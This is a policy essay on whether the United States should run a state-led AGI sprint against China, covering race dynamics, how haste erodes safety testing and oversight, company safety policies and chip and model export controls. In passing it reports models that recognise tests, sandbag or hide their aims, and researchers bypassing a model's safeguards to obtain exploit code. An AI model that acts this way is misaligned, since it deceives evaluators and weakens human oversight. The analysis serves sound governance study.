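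A recent example suggests that an AI lead can bring a large but not decisive advantage. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If China had developed such a model first, it could have used it to break into American infrastructure. But that would not have disarmed the United States, and the advantage would have shrunk as defenders got similar tools.

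It is also unclear whether a quick transition would be more dangerous than a slow one. One question in the Perry World House collection is whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. Sarah Kreps argues there that accelerating development could improve strategic stability, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster. If the main danger is uncertainty about who is ahead, getting through the period before AGI quickly has some value even if it brings no decisive advantage.

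### Whether a rival is racing

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China's leaders did not yet take AGI seriously but would do so as AI revenues and capabilities grew. China could then catch up by building more than the United States and stealing its algorithms. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also make 7-nanometre chips, an older generation that is still good enough for training AI. American laboratories had weak security, so Chinese spies might not need the algorithms if they could steal the weights of a finished model.

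Anthropic's newer evidence makes China look more dependent on American technology. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It attributes the strength of Chinese models to talented researchers, smuggled chips, rented computers abroad and distillation. If this is right, the United States can slow China down by blocking the smuggling, rentals and distillation, which weakens the case for sprinting.

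Critics doubt China's intention to race more than its ability to do so. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They note that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it loosened export controls on advanced Nvidia chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that an American sprint could create the rival it was meant to beat, by convincing China that it must race to avoid domination.

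Aschenbrenner proposes assuming a full Chinese effort and preparing for it. This is reasonable for precautions that take years, such as securing laboratories, but a sprint can provoke the Chinese effort it is meant to guard against. It also relies on a political forecast. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his predictions, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on the behaviour of political coalitions.

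### How much worse a rival's victory would be

Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders or join a revolt. Aschenbrenner fears that robotic forces would remove this limit, and that AI could check every citizen for disloyalty, making a dictatorship permanent. He prefers democracy because, he argues, nobody knows what the right values are, so it is important to keep institutions that can correct mistakes. Anthropic also worries that AI would let governments repress people without relying on human enforcers, and points to China's use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang.

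Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance if the United States stayed a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would stay one. If superintelligence can overpower other countries, the few people who control it can probably overpower their fellow citizens too. Those people might be the managers of one company, the head of a government project or part of the security establishment. A hurried, secret project would give Congress, the courts and the public little chance to impose limits on them.

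As a safeguard, developers could design the system to refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. But someone would have to decide which principles it follows and who may change them, and a sprint leaves little time for that. Aschenbrenner himself expects anyone with this power to find it hard to resist, and hopes the American constitutional tradition will restrain its use.

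This objection does not make an American victory as bad as a Chinese one, since China starts with far fewer checks on its leaders. But an American victory might end American democracy, so the difference between the two outcomes is smaller than the difference between the two political systems today. If the winner loses control of its AI, the difference in outcomes could disappear altogether.

### Whether sprinting improves the odds of winning

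A sprint can gain time by adding resources or by removing obstacles such as safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the second method, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This method makes sense only if three assumptions hold: a sprint produces a lasting lead, safety rules cause enough delay to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

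Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Researchers changed jobs, developers released open models, and the cost of running a model fell 280-fold in about two years. Those figures are now old, however, and the convergence they seemed to show did not end in parity. American public models have kept a short lead of three to ten months.

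Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could extend their lead over China to 12–24 months by 2028. Most of the gain would come from denying China chips and access to American models. This supports slowing China's progress, but it gives little reason to drop safety rules at home.

On delay, Abiri collects cases in which well-designed rules sped up innovation. A British programme that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, reforms that included fixed review deadlines helped reduce the median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to about 9.9. But these examples compare good regulation with worse regulation, and a sprinting government could choose to have none. Even by the highest estimate of the American lead, a 9.9-month review would use up nearly all of it. China's own rules are better evidence.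 Baidu had to hold back its chatbot Ernie Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed a mandatory security assessment. Modest American safety rules therefore need not put American companies at a disadvantage, but rules that cause long delays could.

Abiri also doubts the security benefit, because quick and lightly governed releases can give rivals and criminals the same dangerous tools. A secret project could avoid this by keeping its models to itself, but it would still need to protect them from theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at levels two to three on a common five-level security scale. Only level five would reliably stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Aschenbrenner agrees that poor security would lose the American lead, so he wants to secure the laboratories first.

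Katzke and Futerman argue that better security could lead to war, because a rival that cannot keep pace by stealing the technology may attack before it falls permanently behind. They see three ways for the United States to sprint without a serious risk of war, each with a problem. China could be unaware of what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The United States could hide its progress, but the project's chips, electricity and staff would be hard to conceal. Or China could think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and leave no time for caution.

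Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. An attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, and a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also raise the risk. Aschenbrenner acknowledges a strong incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival gets too far ahead. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that Stokes has already called for the United States to start preparing drills in response to China's AI development. Chinese planners could likewise consider striking American data centres.

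### Whether the winner can control what it builds

Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control seriously and uses it as an argument for sprinting. Developers may need to pause for six months at a critical point, or move much of their compute from improving AI to making it safe. A country with a two-year lead could use part of it to do this, but one with a two-month lead would probably keep going for fear of being overtaken. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting safety rules.

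Anthropic similarly expects a close race to discourage testing and regulation, and thinks safety talks with China will go best if the United States has a large lead. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. By 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In American government tests that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a model from China's DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support preferring an American winner, but they do not show that an American developer could control superintelligence, which is much harder than making a model refuse harmful requests.

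Another argument for speed is that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that faster development gives researchers less time to learn from each model before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also achieve little if competition prevents a developer from stopping when a model fails. Even if the research made AGI obedient, that would directly remove only one of several dangers. Someone could still misuse the AGI, a rival could start a war to stop it, or people could gradually hand over so much power to AI that they lost control of society.

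Katzke and Futerman's most important objection is that the case for racing assumes conditions that make superintelligence hardest to control. To give its owner a decisive advantage, superintelligence must be powerful enough to defeat any military, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. It must also improve so fast that rivals cannot catch up, and at that pace safety methods may stop working before anyone can replace them. Some supporters of winning the race accept part of this objection. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, urges the "Free World" to win but says that any winner would still face existential risks.

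Using a lead to work on safety is sound in principle, but the lead must be long enough. By the public measures for late 2026, a six-month pause would turn a three-month lead into a three-month deficit, or cut a ten-month lead to four months. The leader must also choose to pause, and Rendall and colleagues question whether the Trump administration would, because they think it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have safe goals. They also doubt that the United States could reach this point without provoking a war, or then get China to accept its terms. The plan works best if the lead comes from security and controls on the rival's chips, because a lead won by cutting corners at home creates problems that the pause must then fix.

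### Where the disagreement lies

Katzke and Futerman use a numerical example to show how the premises interact. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence. American leaders consider that outcome as bad as losing control of their own system, whether or not China controls its system. They would then choose to build, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than 20%.

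The table varies this example with invented numbers. Losing control counts as a loss of 100. In the rows where Chinese control is half as bad, China also has a 10% chance of losing control.

| Assumptions | Expected loss from building | Expected loss from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 20 |
| Haste raises the American risk of losing control to 30% | 30 | 20 |
| Chinese control is half as bad as losing control | 10 | 11 |
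| Chinese control is half as bad, and American restraint cuts China's chance of building to 10% | 10 | 5.5 |
| Chinese control is half as bad, and China's chance of building is 90% | 10 | 49.5 |

Both sides agree that a world dominated by China would be worse than one led by a democratic United States, but they differ on how much worse. Their larger disagreements are about how likely China is to build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and how much haste increases the risk of losing control. The case for building is strong, even with a substantial risk, if China is almost certain to go ahead, but weak if China is mainly reacting to the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

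Whether China would hold back depends partly on whether an agreement could work. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be too easy to break. When the Cold War powers reduced their nuclear arsenals, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating, but a few months of cheating on superintelligence might be enough to gain one. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could verify an agreement, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This is doubtful while companies train commercial models in the same kind of data centre that such a project would use. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably allow developers to build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement might therefore give safety researchers years more to work without solving the problem permanently.

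Some preparations are useful whichever side is right. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND proposal, "Freedom of Action", to keep American options open because nobody knows how the transition to superintelligence will go. It recommends spending on AI safety, tracking compute at home and abroad, developing technology to verify agreements, and planning for emergencies. Better information about compute, for example, could reveal a Chinese sprint early or give Washington grounds to hold back.

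## How a state-led sprint weakens safety precautions

No government has run an AGI sprint, so all the evidence on how one would affect safety is indirect. Most of it comes from AI companies, which compete with each other and publish some of their safety rules. A state-led sprint would add official secrecy, a chain of command and political deadlines to the competitive pressure these companies already face.

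### How haste reduces safety

Developers first train a model on text and other data, a stage called pretraining. They then shape its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. They usually use the model internally before releasing it. Safety work belongs in every stage, because a thief can copy the weights before release and a capable model could escape control during training, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

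Testing is the easiest part of this work to shorten, because nobody sees what a longer test would have found. When OpenAI updated its main safety policy in April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. OpenAI was also relying more on automated tests, which help it develop products faster. Automation lets a company test more often, so a shorter review is not necessarily worse. But some of the most important tests are expensive. To learn whether a model could guide an amateur through making and using a biological weapon, evaluators have to examine the whole process, not just check the model's answers to separate factual questions.

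Haste also draws compute and staff away from safety. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring in August 2026, after unreleased AI models caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute bill. A project that dropped it could do roughly 20% more work on the same chips. Many safety researchers could also work on capabilities, so a leader who feels behind could reassign them.

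A sprint makes warning signs easier to dismiss, because stopping immediately loses time while the danger is usually uncertain. If tests are inconclusive, a leader who thinks a rival is close may decide to accept some risk of catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse expects organisations to favour people whose risk assessments are less cautious, unless strong safeguards prevent it. Better models worsen the problem, because some can recognise a test and deliberately underperform or hide their aims. A team in a hurry then has a reason to conclude from a clean result that the model is safe, when it may have deceived the testers.

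Competitors also keep their best models and methods secret from one another, which hides them from independent researchers too. With fewer outsiders checking the work, a mistaken assumption can last longer.

A project becomes harder to stop as people invest more in it. By the time it is close to AGI, its leaders have spent billions and made promises, and they would have to admit that earlier decisions were wrong to call the system unsafe. Few people leave at that stage, although the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project before it finished the bomb.

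### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both added provisions about competitors to their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which covers the most severe risks from its models. Under this clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

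Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Its conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its standards quietly or without limit, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. If several companies adopted the same clause, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards, even if each stayed a little safer than the least safe company.

The clause may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, though it still used the framework in September to assess its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

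Anthropic made a larger change. In 2023, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer reported that version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, removed the promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

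Anthropic's current policy makes some of its commitments depend on what competitors do. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
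| All close competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No specific commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

Advocates of a sprint usually say that a careless rival is close behind. A developer's safety promises are weakest when it believes this, even if the belief is mistaken.

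*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that honesty about these limits is better than promises a company would not keep. It also warns that others may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, so a loosened version could spread in the same way.

### What companies did under pressure in 2026

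Companies could still slow down despite the pressure. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article on the news site ai-today.org.

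In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

In November, Axios published Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profits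 first.

Anonymous sources cannot show how common these views are, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

#### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model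 to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

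The figure is the difference between two forecasts of when dangerous capabilities will arrive, one with the delay and one without it. It is a median, so under the model a longer postponement is about as likely as a shorter one. The figure is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run, not its research. Staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the next run may start six weeks late but make better use of its compute.

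Anthropic's security and alignment teams still get six weeks to work before the run begins, not just two or three days, and the estimate does not measure how much safer the new model will be. But the delay barely changes how long society has to prepare for dangerous AI. It also sets Anthropic's progress back by far less than six weeks, which makes such a delay easier for a competitor to accept. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. If so, the delay would have set Anthropic back even less.

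Delaying the use of new models in research has a larger effect than the one-time training delay because the wait recurs with each new model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Lifland estimates that if this wait applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026).

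### What state control adds

The race between private companies already shortens tests, leaves few resources for safety and creates pressure to ignore warnings. A state-led sprint could worsen all three, mainly by removing things that now help companies correct their mistakes.

Classification would shut out most outside critics. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who have roughly the same access as employees. In a classified project, they would need security clearances and could not freely publish their findings. Officials might also divide the work into compartments, so that a researcher who saw one worrying result would not know about a similar one elsewhere. Nearly everything outsiders know about safety inside the leading companies comes from the companies' own publications and from employees who speak out, but an employee who described a classified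 model to a reporter could go to prison.

Secrecy would also weaken what Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. This account of Anthropic's influence is self-interested, but the mechanism is plausible. The mechanism depends on staff who can compare employers and rivals who can see what others do, and a single secret project would have neither.

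A military chain of command would make objections riskier. A company researcher who disagrees can often move to a competitor, but a military officer's career depends on superiors who have been assigned to finish the project. Several civilian agencies have dissent channels for employees to challenge decisions, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people have often been deterred from using them by fear of retaliation, which has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it. The federal office that protects whistleblowers calls the legal protection for people who use these channels "untested".

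Contractors, who would probably do much of the work, have legal protection if they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That test is hard to meet for someone who suspects a model is hiding its aims but cannot say what it will do or when. One proposed reform would protect anyone who reasonably believes that reporting a concern makes a catastrophe less likely.

A chain of command also has advantages. A president could halt every training run in the project with one order, whereas no company executive can halt a competitor's. An order to slow down would be carried out as efficiently as an order to speed up, so much depends on what the people at the top want.

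Political deadlines make caution less likely. They follow elections and budgets, which are unrelated to how long it takes to make a model safe. Amodei could move a training run from November to January and say that he might postpone it again. But to delay, a president who had promised AGI before an election would have to admit a public failure, perhaps without being able to reveal the classified reason. Congress might also cut the project's funding if it seemed to be falling behind.

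State control also creates a conflict of interest. A government can investigate a private developer or block its model without having its own reputation tied to the result. If the government runs the project, the officials who judge the danger work for the same administration that wants AGI quickly.

### The case for a single government project

A single government project could still be safer than several competing companies. If it absorbed or replaced private efforts, it would end the race between American companies and could set one standard for when to pause, without giving the least careful company an advantage. The Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, might allow the government to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether a president could do this without new legislation or court approval.

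A single national project could gain a lot of time. A six-week delay can use up much of a company's lead over its nearest American competitor. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and the same delay would use up only 12–23% of a national project's lead if it were that long.

Better security would help preserve that lead. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to protect model weights from a determined state without government help. Developers with secure weights could pause without worrying that a rival would steal their model and continue developing it.

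*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that fewer projects mean fewer chances of reckless deployment or malicious use, and that governments are usually more patient than companies. It also quotes a warning that national security officials include both the cautious people who have managed nuclear deterrence for decades and the kind who ran the Iran-Contra affair, a secret and illegal operation in the 1980s. The post says government control would probably worsen the race between countries, and it does not conclude that control would be good overall.

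The argument about patience supports government control but not a sprint, because a government that launches a sprint has already decided to hurry. The project also still faces the foreign rival that justified it, and in Polborn's model a race is usually most dangerous with two competitors. The project is safer only if its leaders use the extra time for safety, but they may try to protect every month of their lead instead.

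### Which safeguards would survive a deadline

Hastings-Woodhouse designed safeguards for a project under direct US government control, drawing on interviews with experts and taking no position on whether such a project is a good idea. The report announces four priorities but names only three:

- **Assess how hard alignment is.** The project should keep measuring whether it is on course to control systems more intelligent than people.
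- **Keep other options open.** Leaders should be able to abandon rapid development if the evidence suggests that it cannot be safe.
- **Plan for the end.** Before AGI arrives, leaders should know how they would use a decisive advantage without violence, let rivals keep their sovereignty and avoid retaliation.

A deadline threatens the second priority most. The project could study alignment and plan for the end while working at full speed, but that research would achieve little if the project's leaders could not act on bad news.

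The design also has seven safety features. The last column of the table is a judgement based mainly on how much each feature would delay the project.

| Feature | What it does | Likely effect of a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Gets warnings from technical staff to leaders and protects people who dissent | Warnings continue, but people hesitate to dissent |
| Pause protocols | Let staff halt training and require proof of safety before each new stage | Brief halts survive, but the standard of proof falls |
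| Board oversight | Gives technical experts power to forbid training or internal use | Survives only if the board's power has a firm legal basis |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Checks the safety work and estimates the chance of catastrophe | Survives, but leaders can ignore the findings |
| Geopolitics division | Tracks rivals and plans for crises such as stolen weights or a threatened attack | Survives, because a sprint needs it anyway |
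| Verification project | Develops ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI | Survives if it has separate staff and money |
| Automated research plan | Limits what AI may do in AI research and directs some of its work to safety | Weakens early, because automated research saves the most time |

Several of these features take little time. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Technical teams would also report on a regular schedule, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. A national laboratory could run the verification project outside the secret programme, with lower security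 requirements and foreign partners.

The risk estimates should come from people who do not decide whether to continue, since those who want a particular decision may adjust the estimates to suit it. Separating the two roles would protect the accuracy of the estimates under a deadline, but it would not require anyone to act on them.

A rushed project could also keep an emergency halt procedure. A worried member of the technical staff would ask a designated colleague to stop the training run, and the project would keep that colleague away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. The person who asked would justify the halt within about an hour, and if the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it within several more hours. Toyota similarly lets any production-line worker stop the line. Leaders might fear that a spy or an opponent of the project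 would abuse this power. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a halt, and a project in a hurry would probably choose that one.

The longer pauses conflict with a deadline. The project would need the board's permission before pretraining, after pretraining, before using a model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or data. A sensible reading of the design is that each approval would require a supermajority, such as at least two-thirds of the vote. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe in a particular setting. Nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

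Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for AI much more advanced than today's. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project with a strict standard would probably have to pause. If its leaders refused to move the deadline, they would have to accept weaker evidence, and in a classified project few outsiders would know that they had lowered the standard.

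The board is therefore the most important feature. The Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, set up in 1945 to advise the president, consulted four physicists who were not full members and whose advice was not binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites today, has its own experts and a legal right to enter the sites. The Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AGI board stronger powers, closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose decisions bind reactor operators.

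Congress would need to pass that law before the sprint gained momentum, and find qualified board members who were not already working on the project. A president could still choose compliant members, and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that fear of a rival could influence how much risk the board accepts. But a legal veto would at least let the board delay the project for more than a few hours against the wishes of the people running it.

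## Export controls extended from chips to AI models

A government that fears a rival can restrict what its companies sell abroad without funding or running an AGI project itself. The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in 2022. In June 2026 it applied the same export control laws to two of Anthropic's AI models, and the company shut them down worldwide the same day.

### How export controls work

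The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. They cover physical goods such as chips, as well as software and technology. They define "technology" narrowly, as information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A company that wants to send a controlled item to a restricted country or customer must apply to BIS for a licence, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application.

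If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China, even though the designs never leave the country. This is called a deemed export, and the company needs a licence for it, just as it would to send the designs to Shanghai.

BIS usually sets controls through published rules, but it can also send an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Public restrictions often follow. A letter lets the government act before a buyer can stock up, but other companies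 don't see it, so they don't learn from it what the government now considers dangerous.

### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just below the limits, and the government tightened the limits a year later.

The Biden administration went much further in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule, which Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* describes as a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and closed AI models. For models, the rule controlled the weights. A company would have needed permission to store a covered model's weights in many foreign data centres, but the rule did not restrict foreigners from using the model over the internet. In May 2025 the Trump administration said the rule would have "stifled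 American innovation", announced that it would rescind it, and stopped enforcing it. The older controls on chips for China remained.

Those controls then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip built to meet the American limits, then allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

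Few H200s reached China at first. On July 14, 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports there had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American licences were not the main obstacle, because BIS had already approved sales, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). China was also limiting imports, and in August it allowed the first deliveries, case by case, to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which have to stay outside mainland China. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, so each allowance comes to roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

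By December 2026 the main American rules were as follows.

| Transaction | American rule |
|---|---|
| Newest chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, to a company in China | Licence required |
| The same chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence required, as BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 |
| Nvidia H200 to a company in China | Licence required; BIS has approved some sales |
| Advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies | Licence required from February 2027 |

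The last rule, which the Commerce Department issued on November 16, covers renting, which lets a Chinese company train a model on chips in another country without importing them. The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). But days after the department issued it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips for China needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

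Enforcement has been uneven too. As of July 2026, BIS had not added any organisation to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global (2026). BIS was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

### Whether the chip controls slowed Chinese AI

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but it is hard to tell by how much, because nobody can observe how fast it would have advanced with unlimited access to American chips. The best evidence for a large effect is the shortage of compute, since Huawei's small output suggests that Chinese developers would buy far more American chips if they could. However, China's public models are still only months behind four years after the first controls, which is evidence against a large effect.

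The two findings are compatible. Smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation partly make up for the missing chips, and Chinese developers may also have bought Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible gap of 18 months in which such purchases needed no licence, though Trump administration officials dispute that the gap existed. The lag in models therefore shows the effect of leaky controls and is weak evidence of what strict ones would do.

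A common objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry. James reports that domestic chips had taken over much of the Chinese market by the time the H200 arrived, and China's import limits suggest that its government wants this to continue. But the market is short of chips, so even a large share of it amounts to little compute. The controls could slow China for several years and leave it less dependent on American suppliers afterwards.

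Model scores may also understate the effect of chip controls on a sprint. Distillation can narrow the gap in scores, but it does not supply the compute needed to run thousands of experiments or millions of AI agents at once. If AI takes over much of AI research, as many advocates of a sprint expect, a chip shortage would matter more than it does now.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems. Fable 5 was open to the public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking attempts. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic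 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give foreign nationals in any country access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

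Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but called the order a misunderstanding.

#### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit one.

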